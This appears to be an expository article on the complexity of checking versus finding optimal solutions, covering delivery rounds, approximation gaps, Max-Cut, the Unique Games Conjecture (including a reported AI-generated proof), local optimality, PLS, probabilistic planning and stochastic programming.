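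If few junctions with value ½ remain, a table can list every way of choosing among them. A city with 1,000 junctions, 10 of which have value ½, needs a table with 1,024 rows. The fractional solution and the table together form the certificate. The table's size stays polynomial in the number of junctions as long as the number with value ½ is at most a constant times the logarithm of the total. But real networks often lack this structure. When Li and Hai tried the reduction on 97 benchmark graphs, it simplified only 12. In the others, nearly all the junctions had value ½.

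### Is the shortest round exactly 98 kilometres?

A manager who doesn't have a round to check might ask whether the shortest one is exactly 98 kilometres long. The answer is "yes" if a round of at most 98 kilometres exists, which is an NP claim, and no round of 97 kilometres or less exists, which is a coNP claim. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced the class DP in 1982 for questions like this, which ask whether an NP condition and a coNP condition both hold. The earlier question about cliques of 50 and 51 people is another example.

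DP contains both NP and coNP, and is larger than either if they differ. A clerk who already has a 98-kilometre round has settled the NP half, which is whether a round of that length exists. The remaining check, that no shorter round exists, is only coNP-complete. Having the solution makes the work easier in this sense, but it removes only the half that was already easy to certify.

Bulut and Ralphs (2021), in *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, argue that the exact-value question is a more natural yes/no version of an optimisation problem than the usual threshold question. Most exact solvers track the value of the best solution found so far and a proven limit on how good any solution could be, and they stop when the two are equal. The threshold question corresponds to only one of these numbers.

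Computing the optimal value is a different task from confirming a proposed one. In 1988 Mark Krentel classified optimisation problems by how many NP questions a polynomial-time algorithm needs answered to compute the optimum. The size of the largest clique among n people lies between 1 and n, so repeated halving finds it with about log₂ n questions. The length of a shortest round may have many digits, and the same method needs a question for each binary digit. Krentel proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find this length with only logarithmically many questions.

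A program that can compute optimal values can also find optimal solutions. Orlin, Punnen and Schulz, in *Integer Programming*, prove this for all integer linear programs. For delivery rounds, their method first changes the distances slightly so that one of the shortest rounds is shorter than all the others by a safe margin. It then lengthens each leg by 1, one leg at a time, and computes the new optimal value, which rises by 1 if the leg is in that round and otherwise stays the same. With 190 possible legs, 191 values are enough to find the whole round. The method needs only a way to compute the optimal value for any distances, not a description of which rounds are allowed.

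### Which distances would make this round the shortest?

Suppose an experienced driver always takes a 98-kilometre round, although the distances in the table allow one of 95. The driver may know about slow junctions that the table doesn't account for. *Inverse optimisation* is the problem of finding the smallest change to the distances that would make the driver's round the shortest.

The natural threshold question is whether some table within a total change of γ makes the driver's round the shortest. Such a table does not obviously serve as an NP certificate, because the verifier would have to confirm that the round is the shortest under it, which is the optimality check again. When γ = 0, the only table allowed is the original one, so the optimality check is the entire question.

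The answer "no" does have a short certificate. Bulut and Ralphs show that if no permitted table works, then some weighted mixture of rounds is shorter on average than the driver's round under *every* permitted table. So for each permitted table, at least one round in the mixture is shorter than the driver's. By a classical theorem of geometry, the mixture needs at most one more round than there are legs, so 191 rounds are enough here, and the verifier can check the average with a simple formula.

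Bulut and Ralphs prove their results for mixed integer linear programs, a broad class in which some variables must be whole numbers and others need not be. The two kinds of bound trade places:

| Question | Original problem | Inverse problem |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a solution at least as good as k? | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is no solution better than k? | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is the best value exactly k? | DP-complete | DP-complete |

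For the inverse problem, it is easy to check evidence that no better solution exists, but not evidence that a proposed solution is allowed. But if the original problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, so does the inverse problem, at least when the size of a change is measured as the sum of the individual changes or the largest of them. Ahuja and Orlin proved this in 2001 using the equivalence of separation and optimisation.

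### Solving again after a small change

Speranza, Bertazzi and Archetti (2003) proved that even when a dispatcher already has a shortest round, finding a new one after adding or removing one stop is NP-hard. For added stops, this is because a fast method for adding one stop could be repeated to build a shortest round from scratch. Three stops have only one possible round, so it is the shortest, and applying the method 17 times would produce a shortest round through 20 stops.

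Finding the shortest round again after one distance changes by one kilometre is no easier. Orlin and colleagues use the scaling idea in smaller steps. They start with a table of zeros, in which all rounds tie for shortest. Doubling all the distances never changes which rounds are shortest, so the shortest round may need repair only when a leg is lengthened by 1. With 190 legs and ten binary digits, at most 1,900 such steps build up the real table. A fast way to repair the shortest round after each step would therefore also be a fast way to solve the original problem from scratch.

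Repairing the round amounts to checking whether the old one is still optimal. If the old round doesn't include the lengthened leg, it is still the shortest. If it does, it is now at most 1 kilometre longer than the best round. The dispatcher has to find out whether a shorter round exists, and any shorter round will be a shortest one. The same 1-kilometre margin appeared in Papadimitriou and Steiglitz's proof.

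Knowing every shortest round for the old table would not help either, according to Böckenhauer, Hromkovič and Sprock (2011), in *Knowing All Optimal Solutions Does Not Help for TSP Reoptimization*. The old round is useful mainly to a dispatcher who will settle for a good round, and then only if no detour is shorter than the direct leg. Under that condition, Böckenhauer, Forlizzi and colleagues (2007), in *On the Approximability of TSP on Local Modifications of Optimally Solved Instances*, use the old round to guarantee a new one at most 1.4 times as long as the shortest. They compare this with the standard algorithm, which starts from nothing and guarantees 1.5. For arbitrary tables, *Reusing Optimal TSP Solutions for Locally Modified Input Instances* finds no worst-case gain from the old round, even for approximate answers.

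## Checking near-optimality and local optimality

A dispatcher who can't confirm that a round is the shortest could check a weaker claim, such as that the round is at most 5% longer than the shortest or that no small change would improve it. Allowing a margin makes the check easy for some problems but doesn't help with others. Checking that no small change would improve a solution can be coNP-hard for functions of continuous variables.

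### Gaps between good and bad instances

For delivery rounds with arbitrary distances, checking that a round is near-optimal remains hard however wide the margin. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz's reduction supplies a round that uses direct roads for every leg but one. Suppose there are 1,000 junctions, each direct road is 1 kilometre long, and every other leg is 1,000,000 kilometres long instead of 2. The supplied round is 1,000,999 kilometres long. If the map has a round trip by direct roads, the shortest round is 1,000 kilometres. Otherwise every round needs a long leg, and the supplied round is the shortest. A clerk who could tell whether a round is at most 1,000 times as long as the shortest could also decide whether the round trip exists. Longer legs give the same result for larger factors.

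The result depends on these unrealistic distances. If no detour is shorter than the direct leg, the clerk can use the shortest set of legs that connects all the stops. No round can be shorter than this set, because removing one leg from any round leaves the stops connected. Driving along the set and back, skipping stops already visited, gives a round at most twice as long as the set. There is therefore always a round that the clerk can easily prove is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

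The 1,000-kilometre example has a *gap*, meaning that the best value is either very good or very bad. Gaps let us derive theorems about certificates from theorems about approximation. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns each formula φ into a maximisation problem whose best value is at least c if φ has a satisfying assignment and at most s if it has none, where c > s. If every true claim of the form "no solution is worth more than s" had a short certificate, then every unsatisfiable φ would have a short certificate of its unsatisfiability, and NP would equal coNP, as in the certificate lemma.

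### Seven clauses out of eight

Max-3SAT is the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible in a formula whose clauses each have three different variables, such as "a or not b or c". Only one of the eight settings of a clause's variables makes it false, so a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, or 700 out of 800.

A fast algorithm can always satisfy at least 700 clauses. It computes the average number of satisfied clauses if the first variable is true and the others are random, and does the same for false. The two averages have a mean of 700, so at least one is 700 or more. The algorithm gives the first variable the value that produces this average, then repeats the process for each remaining variable, keeping the earlier choices fixed.

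Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to approximate Max-3SAT within a factor noticeably better than 7/8. For every ε > 0, a polynomial-time reduction turns each formula into a Max-3SAT instance. Some assignment satisfies every clause of the instance if the original formula is satisfiable, and no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses if it isn't. With ε = 0.01 and 800 clauses, the best assignment satisfies either all 800 or at most 708. Therefore, if every true claim that no assignment beats 7/8 + ε had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP.

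The same gap makes it hard to judge a particular assignment. Suppose the fast algorithm returns one that satisfies 700 clauses, and the clerk has to decide whether that is at least 95% of the best possible number. The answer is yes if the best is at most 708, since 700 is at least 98.8% of that, and no if the best is 800, since 700 is only 87.5% of that. (If the assignment had satisfied more than 708 clauses, the clerk would know that the best is 800.) The near-optimality check is coNP-complete for every fixed fraction between 7/8 and 1. At 7/8 it is trivial for this assignment, because 700 is at least 7/8 of any number up to 800.

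Håstad's proof uses *probabilistically checkable proofs*, which a verifier can test by reading only a few symbols. But once one problem has a gap, a little arithmetic can establish a gap for another. Ni (2026) gives a short example in *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut*. Max-3-Cut is the problem of colouring the vertices of a network with three colours to maximise the total weight of the "cut" edges, which join vertices of different colours.

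Ni starts with equations such as x + y + z = 1, where every variable is 0, 1 or 2 and arithmetic is modulo 3. A random assignment satisfies a third of them. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to tell systems in which almost all the equations can hold together from systems in which no assignment satisfies much more than a third. Ni makes each variable a vertex, with its colour as its value, and replaces each equation with a small network called a *gadget*:

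| Right-hand side | Weight of gadget | Weight cut if x + y + z = 0 | Weight cut otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 | 32 |
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 11 |

The gadgets for 1 and 2 are identical, so they can't distinguish x + y + z = 1 from x + y + z = 2. Ni deals with this by noting that swapping the values 1 and 2 throughout an assignment gives another assignment, which also satisfies at most about a third of the equations in a bad system.

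Three equations, one with each right-hand side, have a total weight of 60. If all three hold, the colouring cuts 36 + 11 + 11 = 58. In a bad system, the gadgets give at least 32 + 9 + 9 = 50 on average, plus 2 for each equation the assignment satisfies and 2 for each equation the swapped assignment satisfies. Each assignment satisfies at most about one equation in three, so the average is at most about 54. It is therefore NP-hard to tell whether the best colouring cuts nearly 29/30 of the weight or barely more than 9/10. Short certificates for every true claim that no colouring cuts much more than 9/10 would again give NP = coNP.

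### Knapsack: rounding the values

In the knapsack problem, a dispatcher wants to load a van with the most valuable set of parcels its weight limit allows. Checking that a load is the best possible is coNP-complete, but a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate, to any fixed accuracy, how close the load's value is to the best possible.

Suppose the limit is 50 kilograms and there are five parcels:

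| Parcel | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 kg | €4,187 |
| B | 15 kg | €3,056 |
| C | 25 kg | €5,093 |
| D | 10 kg | €1,948 |
| E | 30 kg | €6,021 |

Someone proposes loading B, C and D, worth €10,097. The clerk rounds every value down to whole hundreds, giving 41, 30, 50, 19 and 60 for A to E. The clerk then records in a table the lightest set of parcels for each rounded total from 0 to 200. The best load for the rounded values is A and E, with a total of 101. Rounding takes less than €100 off each of the five parcels, so no load is worth more than 10,100 + 500 = €10,600. The proposed load is therefore worth at least 95% of the best.

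Rounding to tens lowers the bound to €10,250 and raises the guarantee to 98.5%, but the table must now run up to 2,028. With no rounding, it would run up to 20,305. Each extra digit makes the table about ten times as long, so exact checking becomes infeasible when the values have 60 digits. For a fixed accuracy, the clerk needs only enough leading digits to keep the total rounding error small. The work grows polynomially with the number of parcels and with 1 divided by the permitted error, which makes the method a *fully polynomial-time approximation scheme*.

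The scheme can't settle borderline cases. Deciding whether a load is within *exactly* 1% of the best is still coNP-complete, because it can be used to find out whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target, a problem that is NP-complete when the numbers and the target can be large. For a target of 50, the weight limit is 50 kilograms, and each number a becomes a parcel that weighs a kilograms and is worth 100a euros. One extra parcel weighs 50 kilograms and is worth €4,949. If some of the numbers add up to 50, the best load is worth €5,000, and the extra parcel falls €1 short of 99% of that. If none do, no other load is worth more than €4,900, so the extra parcel is the best load.

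The scheme does provide a tolerant check, which accepts every load within 1% of the best, rejects every load more than 2% short, and may decide either way in between. For Max-3SAT, even this tolerant check is coNP-hard, because the assignments in Håstad's instances are either about 1% short of the best or more than 11% short.

### Max-Cut: an upper bound for every cut

Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the vertices of a network into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. In the 1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an algorithm that produces a good cut and an upper bound on the number of edges any cut could have.

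The algorithm gives each vertex an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions. If the arrows at the two ends of an edge form an angle θ, the edge scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 1 if the arrows point in opposite directions and 0 if they point the same way. An ordinary cut is the special case in which every arrow points in one of two opposite directions. The highest total score that any arrangement of arrows can reach, U, is therefore at least the size of the largest cut. Finding U means solving a *semidefinite program*, which computers can do in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

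To get a cut, the algorithm slices the space through the centre in a random direction and groups the vertices by the side their arrows fall on. The slice separates the ends of an edge with probability θ/π, with θ in radians. Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, write the worst ratio of this probability to the score, with ρ for cos θ, as

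α = min over −1 ≤ ρ < 1 of (arccos ρ / π) ÷ ((1 − ρ)/2) ≈ 0.878.

The worst case is ρ ≈ −0.689, an angle of about 134 degrees. The average cut therefore has at least 0.878 U edges.

In a ring of five vertices, the best arrangement turns each arrow 144 degrees from the one before. Every edge then scores about 0.905, so U is about 4.52. No cut can therefore have 5 edges, and a clerk with a cut of 4 can prove that it is the largest. In a network of 100 separate rings, U is about 452, while the largest cut has 400 edges. A clerk who uses only the bound for the whole network learns that a cut of 400 is at least 88% of the largest, but not that it is the largest.

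The clerk can compare U with any cut, whoever produced it, and check whether the cut has at least 0.878 U edges. Every maximum cut passes, because the random slices cut at least that many edges on average. But a cut with 90% of the maximum might have only 79% of U, and would then fail even though it is within a factor of 0.878 of the maximum.

The factor 0.878 is a worst case over all networks. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that if some cut includes a fraction 1 − ε of the edges, the algorithm's average cut includes at least about 1 − (2/π)√ε of them. When the largest cut has 99% of the edges, the algorithm is guaranteed nearly 94% on average. The factor is also slightly better for sparse networks. If no vertex has more than d edges, Buhai and colleagues improve it by roughly 1/d and prove that no fast algorithm can gain more, apart from logarithmic factors.

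### The Unique Games Conjecture

For general networks, a theorem by Håstad, combined with a gadget by Trevisan, Sorkin, Sudan and Williamson, rules out any factor above 16/17 (about 0.941) unless P = NP. For two decades, hardness results for factors between 0.878 and 0.941 depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

A *unique game* is a list of constraints on pairs of variables. All the variables have the same number of possible values, and in each constraint the value of either variable determines the value of the other. One such constraint is "x − y = 3 modulo 7". If all the constraints can be satisfied at once, a solution is easy to find by choosing a value for one variable, working out the others from the constraints, and starting again with a different value if there is a contradiction.

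This method breaks down if even a few constraints must be violated, because an error at one step carries through to every later step. Khot conjectured that no fast method can replace it. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) states the conjecture as the claim that, for every ε > 0, there is a number of values for which it is NP-hard to distinguish the case where some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from the case where no assignment satisfies more than a fraction ε.

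In 2007 Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell proved that the conjecture makes 0.878 the exact limit for Max-Cut. Their reduction produces networks in which the largest cut has either about 84% or about 74% of the edges, and 74/84 is about 0.88. Prasad Raghavendra then extended the result to all *constraint satisfaction problems*, which include Max-Cut and Max-3SAT. Under the conjecture, a standard semidefinite program gives the best factor that any fast algorithm can guarantee for each of these problems. The program also gives an upper bound on the optimum, so a solution that reaches this factor of the bound is proven to be within that factor of optimal. Beating the factor in every case would then require P = NP to find the solutions and NP = coNP to certify them.

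The conjecture was open until 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published a proof written by one of its AI models. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) reports that the theorem gives a deterministic polynomial-time reduction from satisfiability to unique games, and that a 475-file version for the proof checker Lean covers the full statement. Determinism matters for certificates because a randomised reduction may occasionally produce the wrong kind of instance, so a certificate for the new instance would not be certain proof about the original formula.

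The proof was much harder for people to check than for Lean. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the proof's release, that apparently nobody had yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

OpenAI also released proofs that don't use the conjecture, and those listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) include proofs that it is NP-hard to approximate Max-Cut beyond a ratio of 0.878 or vertex cover within a factor below 2. In the camera version of vertex cover, a city that has 40 roads with no junctions in common needs at least 40 cameras. If all the remaining roads touch at least one of these 40, placing cameras at both ends of the 40 roads covers every road with 80 cameras, which is provably at most twice the minimum.

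| Problem | Factor that fast algorithms guarantee | Hardness proved without OpenAI's results | Hardness proved with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-3SAT | 7/8 | above 7/8 | above 7/8 |
| Max-Cut | 0.878 | above 16/17 ≈ 0.941 | above 0.878 |
| Max-3-Cut | 0.836 | above 27/29 ≈ 0.931 | above 0.836 |
| Vertex cover | 2 | below √2 ≈ 1.414 | below 2 |

The factors for the first three problems are fractions of the maximum, and the factor for vertex cover is a multiple of the minimum.

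Rumours of OpenAI's proof also led Fei and colleagues to publish a theorem about colouring sooner. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Minzer heard the rumours on 11 September, in messages suggesting that it was time to share any results. A valid colouring of a network gives the ends of every edge different colours. The theorem implies that, for any fixed k ≥ 3, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks that can be coloured with three colours from networks that need more than k. If NP ≠ coNP, some networks therefore need more than a thousand colours but have no short proof that they need more than three.

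### Is this point a local minimum?

A point is a *local minimum* of a function if no point sufficiently close to it has a lower value. Checking this involves only nearby points, but that doesn't always make it easy. The standard calculus test confirms a local minimum if the first derivatives are zero and the second derivatives show that the function curves upwards in every direction, but it is inconclusive when the function is flat to second order in some direction.

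Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁⁴ − 4x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴

at the origin. All the first and second derivatives are zero there. Along either axis the function rises like x⁴. Along the line x₁ = x₂ = t, however, it equals t⁴ − 4t⁴ + t⁴ = −2t⁴, so it falls and the origin is not a local minimum. If the coefficient 4 were 2, the function would be (x₁² − x₂²)², which is never negative, and the origin would be a local minimum. The derivative test gives the same result for both functions.

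The two-variable case takes only a little algebra. With more variables, write y₁ for x₁², y₂ for x₂², and so on. The function f becomes yᵀMy, where M is the matrix with 1s on the diagonal and −2s elsewhere. Halving every variable divides f by 16, so if f is negative anywhere, it is also negative arbitrarily close to the origin. The origin is therefore a local minimum exactly when yᵀMy ≥ 0 for every y with no negative entries. A matrix with this property is called *copositive*.

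Checking whether yᵀMy is non-negative for *every* y is easy, because standard methods can tell whether a matrix has a negative eigenvalue. Copositivity requires this only for y with no negative entries, yet it is harder to check. Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi proved in 1987 that deciding whether a matrix is copositive is coNP-complete.

One way to see the difficulty is through *independent sets*, which are sets of vertices with no edges between them. Deciding whether a network has an independent set of more than k vertices is NP-complete. Give each vertex i a variable xᵢ and let

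f(x) = k(Σᵢ xᵢ⁴ + 2 Σ over edges ij of xᵢ²xⱼ²) − (Σᵢ xᵢ²)².

If k + 1 vertices form an independent set, setting their variables to t and the others to 0 makes the edge terms vanish. This leaves k(k + 1)t⁴ − (k + 1)²t⁴ = −(k + 1)t⁴, so f is negative for any nonzero t, however small. If there is no such set, a theorem that Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 implies that f is never negative. The origin is therefore a local minimum exactly when no independent set has more than k vertices.

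With k = 2 and three vertices with no edges, the function is (x₁² − x₂²)² when x₃ = 0, and it has the same form for the other pairs. Changing only two variables from the origin therefore never lowers the function. Setting all three to t ≠ 0 gives −3t⁴, which is negative, so the origin is not a local minimum. If an edge joins vertices 1 and 2, the function becomes (x₁² + x₂² − x₃²)², and the origin is a local minimum. In larger networks, lowering the function may require changing many variables together, and the person checking doesn't know which ones.

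Panos Pardalos and Georg Schnitger proved in 1988 that checking local optimality is also NP-hard for quadratic functions with linear constraints. For example, if no entry of y may be negative, y = 0 is a local minimum of yᵀMy exactly when M is copositive. Without the constraints, the derivative test is enough to check local optimality for any quadratic function.

These results don't show that local minima are hard to find, since a solver might be able to find one that is easy to check. Pardalos and Stephen Vavasis listed the complexity of finding a local minimum as an open problem in 1992. Amir Ali Ahmadi and Jeffrey Zhang answered it for quadratic functions on a *polytope*, a bounded region with flat faces. They showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a local minimum, or even a point within distance 2ⁿ of one, where n is the number of variables. They also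 showed that fast algorithms can check whether a given point is a local minimum when the function is a polynomial of degree three and there are no constraints.

### Local search with a fixed list of changes

Local search on discrete problems avoids this difficulty by restricting which changes it considers. For a delivery round, a common choice is to remove two legs and reconnect the pieces the other way. A round through 20 stops has 170 such changes, few enough for a clerk to try them all.

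In 1988 David Johnson, Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class PLS, for "polynomial local search", to study problems of this kind. A problem in PLS has three polynomial-time algorithms. One produces a starting solution, another computes a solution's value, and the third either finds a better neighbour or reports that none exists. Checking local optimality is easy by definition, because the third algorithm does it.

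Finding a local optimum may still be hard. In Max-Cut with weighted edges, local search can move one vertex at a time to the other group. Each move must increase the total weight cut, so the search eventually stops. It takes at most as many steps as there are edges if all the weights are 1, but it can take exponentially many if the weights have many digits. Alejandro Schäffer and Yannakakis proved that finding a local optimum of this kind is complete for PLS, so any fast algorithm for it, whether or not it uses local search, would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

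This hardness differs from NP-hardness. A local optimum always exists and is quick to check. If finding one were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP, because a short record of the local optima used to decide that a formula is unsatisfiable would certify that it is.

Local optimality can also guarantee that a solution is within some factor of the global optimum. In weighted Max-Cut, if moving a single vertex to the other side never increases the cut's weight, then at least half the weight of the edges at each vertex crosses the cut. Summing over all vertices shows that the cut has at least half the total edge weight, so it has at least half the weight of the best cut.

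### When every local optimum is global

In some neighbourhoods, every local optimum is also a global optimum. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz call these neighbourhoods *exact*. Suppose a company wants the cheapest set of cables that connects 20 towns. A set without redundant cables has 19, leaving 171 possible links unused. If no swap of one cable for one unused link keeps the towns connected and lowers the cost, the set is the cheapest possible. There are at most 171 × 19 = 3,249 swaps, so a clerk can check global optimality by trying them all.

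An exact neighbourhood for delivery rounds exists, because one could make every round a neighbour of every other. In any exact neighbourhood, a fast test for a better neighbour would also be a fast check that a round is the shortest, and that check is coNP-complete. So unless P = NP, no exact neighbourhood for delivery rounds has a polynomial-time test for local optimality. A version of the argument with very long legs gives a stronger result. If P ≠ NP and every step of a local search takes polynomial time, then for any fixed factor the search will stop on some instances at a round that exceeds the shortest by more than that factor.

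## Solutions whose value is itself hard to compute

For delivery rounds, assignments and cuts, it was easy to check whether a solution met a threshold, even when it was hard to tell whether it was the best. The threshold check can become hard when a solution's value depends on chance, on someone else's response, or on the worst that could happen.

### A plan with random outcomes

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, use the example of a sand castle. Digging a moat succeeds half the time. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Under the plan "dig, dig, build", there is a moat by the time of building with probability 3/4, so the plan succeeds with probability

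3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 7/16.

To evaluate a longer plan, one can keep a table of the probability of each possible state of the beach and update it after every action. Two yes/no facts (whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle) give 4 states, and 100 such facts give 2¹⁰⁰. The description of a problem with 100 facts may still fit on a few pages, because it only has to give the effect of each action on each fact.

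For problems with such compact descriptions, Littman and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given plan succeeds with more than a given probability is PP-complete. Their proof of hardness uses a plan with only one action, so producing the plan is trivial and all the difficulty lies in evaluating it. The action sets each variable of a given formula by a coin toss and reaches the goal if the resulting assignment makes the formula true. The plan therefore succeeds with probability above 1/2 exactly when more than half of all assignments satisfy the formula, and deciding whether they do is a standard PP-complete problem.

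Computing the exact probability means counting the satisfying assignments, which is a #P problem. The dispatcher's halving trick connects the two classes, because 101 threshold questions are enough to determine the count for a formula with 100 variables.

Short certificates don't make these values easy to check in general unless NP = coNP, because PP contains coNP. Nobody knows how to give a short proof that *most* assignments satisfy an arbitrary formula, although a prover can convince a verifier of the exact count by answering the verifier's random questions.

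Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm with immediate answers to PP questions can decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. If plan evaluation belonged to the hierarchy's tenth level, the levels above the eleventh would therefore contain nothing new, but most theorists expect every level to be larger than the one below.

### The gap one level up

Finding a good plan of limited length is complete for the class NPᴾᴾ, which is defined like NP except that the verifier gets immediate answers to PP questions. The plan serves as the certificate, and the verifier uses a PP question to check whether its value exceeds the threshold. In the standard complete problem, the planner sets some of a formula's variables, coin tosses set the rest, and the aim is to make the formula true more than half the time. With 20 variables to set and 80 coins, there are about a million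 plans, and the value of each is the number of the 2⁸⁰ coin outcomes that make the formula true.

Suppose the planner had a black box that instantly evaluated any plan. Checking a plan would take one query, but finding a good one would still seem to require an exponential number. This would be a generation-verification gap one level up, between a single evaluation and a search that uses many, though as with P and NP, nobody has proved that the gap exists.

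A fast *program* for evaluating plans would be more useful than the box, because it would give P = PP and therefore P = NP. Whether the program accepts any plan would then be an NP question with a fast answer. So evaluating plans and finding them are polynomial-time equivalent by the usual definition, even though a box that evaluates plans doesn't obviously help enough with finding them. The argument depends on Cook's method of turning a program's steps into a formula, which can't be applied to a sealed box because its steps are hidden.

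When plans may contain loops, the gap between checking and finding a plan disappears, even for someone who has the box. Littman and colleagues show that evaluating such a plan and deciding whether a good one exists are both PSPACE-complete. An algorithm with enough memory to evaluate one plan can reuse that memory to try the others one at a time. The familiar gap returns if the problem lists every state explicitly, because evaluation then takes polynomial time while finding a short plan is NP-complete.

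### How much fuel to stock

In a *two-stage stochastic program*, the decision-maker makes one decision before some of the random data are known and can make another afterwards. The value of the first decision is its own cost plus the average cost of the best follow-up.

Suppose a depot stocks β litres of fuel. Each customer then orders a random amount, with every amount from zero up to that customer's maximum equally likely, and the depot buys whatever it lacks at €1 a litre. The solution is a single number, β, but its value includes the expected shortfall

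E[max(total orders − β, 0)].

Hanasusanto, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015), in *A Comment on “Computational Complexity of Stochastic Programming Problems”*, prove that computing this expectation is #P-hard, even if an exponentially small error is allowed. An extra litre in stock saves a euro if and only if orders exceed the stock. As β rises, the expected shortfall therefore falls at a rate equal to the probability of a shortage, which can be calculated from two very accurate values of the expectation at neighbouring stock levels. That probability is the volume of a cube with one corner sliced off and one dimension for each customer. Dyer and Frieze proved in 1988 that computing such volumes is #P-hard.

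Martin Dyer and Leen Stougie published a proof of #P-hardness in 2006, but Hanasusanto and colleagues found an error in it. Dyer and Stougie had equated the volume with 1 minus the expected shortfall, when they should have subtracted the rate at which the expected shortfall falls as the stock increases. With four customers who each order up to 1 litre and a stock of 1 litre, the expected shortfall is 1 + 1/120, so their formula gives a volume of −1/120. The correct volume, which is the chance that the stock is enough, is 1/24.

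If the problem lists only a few possible outcomes, a linear program can include a copy of the follow-up decision for each one, and the whole problem is easy. But Buchheim (2026), in *On the complexity of two-stage stochastic linear optimization with small second stage*, proves that a single random number is enough to make the problem hard. The proof takes a network with n vertices and uses a modest number of linear constraints to describe a polygon with 2ⁿ corners (about a billion when n is 30), one for each set of vertices. Further constraints cut off the corner of every set that contains both ends of an edge. Each cut removes the same tiny area, so the remaining area gives the number of independent sets, which are the sets whose corners were not cut. The polygon's average height at a random horizontal position is its area divided by its width, and that average is the expected cost in a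 two-stage program.

For these linear programs, computing values and finding good decisions are about equally hard, and a sealed box that does either one is enough to do the other. The total cost is a convex function of the early decision, so someone who could compute values accurately could use standard methods to move downhill to the minimum. Best decisions can also be used to compute values. If a decision-maker can buy an uncertain payoff at a price c, buying is best when the payoff is worth more than c on average, so repeatedly halving the price range finds that average. Buchheim's method needs at most 3n + 4 such decisions.

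### Late projects and word of mouth

Project planners often estimate a finishing date from the average duration of each job, which can be misleading. *Scheduling under Uncertainty* (Möhring, 2001) gives an example with eight jobs that run side by side, each taking between 0 and 2 weeks, with an average of one week. The estimate for the project is therefore one week, but the probability that all eight jobs finish by then is only 1/256.

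If the jobs run in parallel and their durations are independent, the probability that they all finish by a given date is the product of the probabilities that each one does. When some jobs must wait for others, the same job may delay several chains of work, so the chains' finishing times are no longer independent. Jane Hagstrom proved in 1988 that computing the probability of finishing by a given date is then #P-complete, even if each job has only two possible durations.

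Ando (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Path Length Distributions with Edges i.i.d. Random*, proves hardness even when all durations are independent and follow the same continuous distribution. The proof starts from a fact about orderings. Suppose one preparation job must end before two finishing jobs can start, and each job takes a random fraction of a day, x for the preparation and y₁ and y₂ for the finishing jobs. The project takes at most a day if x ≤ 1 − y₁ and x ≤ 1 − y₂, that is, if x is the smallest of x, 1 − y₁ and 1 − y₂. These three numbers are equally likely to fall in any order, so the probability is 1/3. With more jobs, the probability is the fraction of all orderings in which every preparation job comes before the finishing jobs that depend on it. Forty jobs have about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orderings, and counting the suitable ones is #P-complete. Ando also gives a polynomial-time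 algorithm for uniformly distributed durations when the network has bounded *treewidth*, meaning roughly that its structure is close to a tree.

Predicting the reach of word-of-mouth marketing involves a similar count. A company gives a product to a few people, and each person who adopts it persuades each contact with some probability. If that probability is 1/2, every subset of the links between people is equally likely to be the one that carries the product, so the chance that it reaches a particular person is the fraction of subsets that connect that person to an initial recipient. *Exact Computation of Influence Spread by Binary Decision Diagrams* (2017) gives this as the reason that the expected number of adopters is #P-hard to compute, and *Sketch-based Influence Maximization and Computation* (2014) notes that the problem is #P-hard even with one initial recipient.

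The company can still find a good set of starters. A greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the person who raises the expected reach most achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reach. *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time* (2012) shows that estimates of the reach are enough for a slightly lower guarantee, so the company can be confident that its choice has at least about 63% of the best possible reach without knowing either figure exactly.

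### When somebody else replies

In a *bilevel* problem, a leader chooses first and a follower then responds with the choice that is best for the follower. Computing the value of the leader's choice requires solving the follower's optimisation problem.

*Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (Grüne, Johannes and colleagues, 2026) uses cliques as its main example. Suppose the leader may remove 5 people from a network and wants no clique of 10 to remain. Checking a choice of 5 people means showing that the rest of the network has no such clique, which is coNP-complete when the clique size is part of the instance. Whether a good choice exists is a question of the Σ₂P form: there is a set of people to remove such that every group of 10 either loses a member or isn't a clique.

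If the follower's problem is easy, the leader's choice is easy to evaluate. Suppose the leader closes ten roads to make the shortest route between two addresses as long as possible. Anyone can evaluate the closures by finding the shortest route on the remaining roads, but choosing the best roads to close is NP-hard when the number of closures is part of the input.

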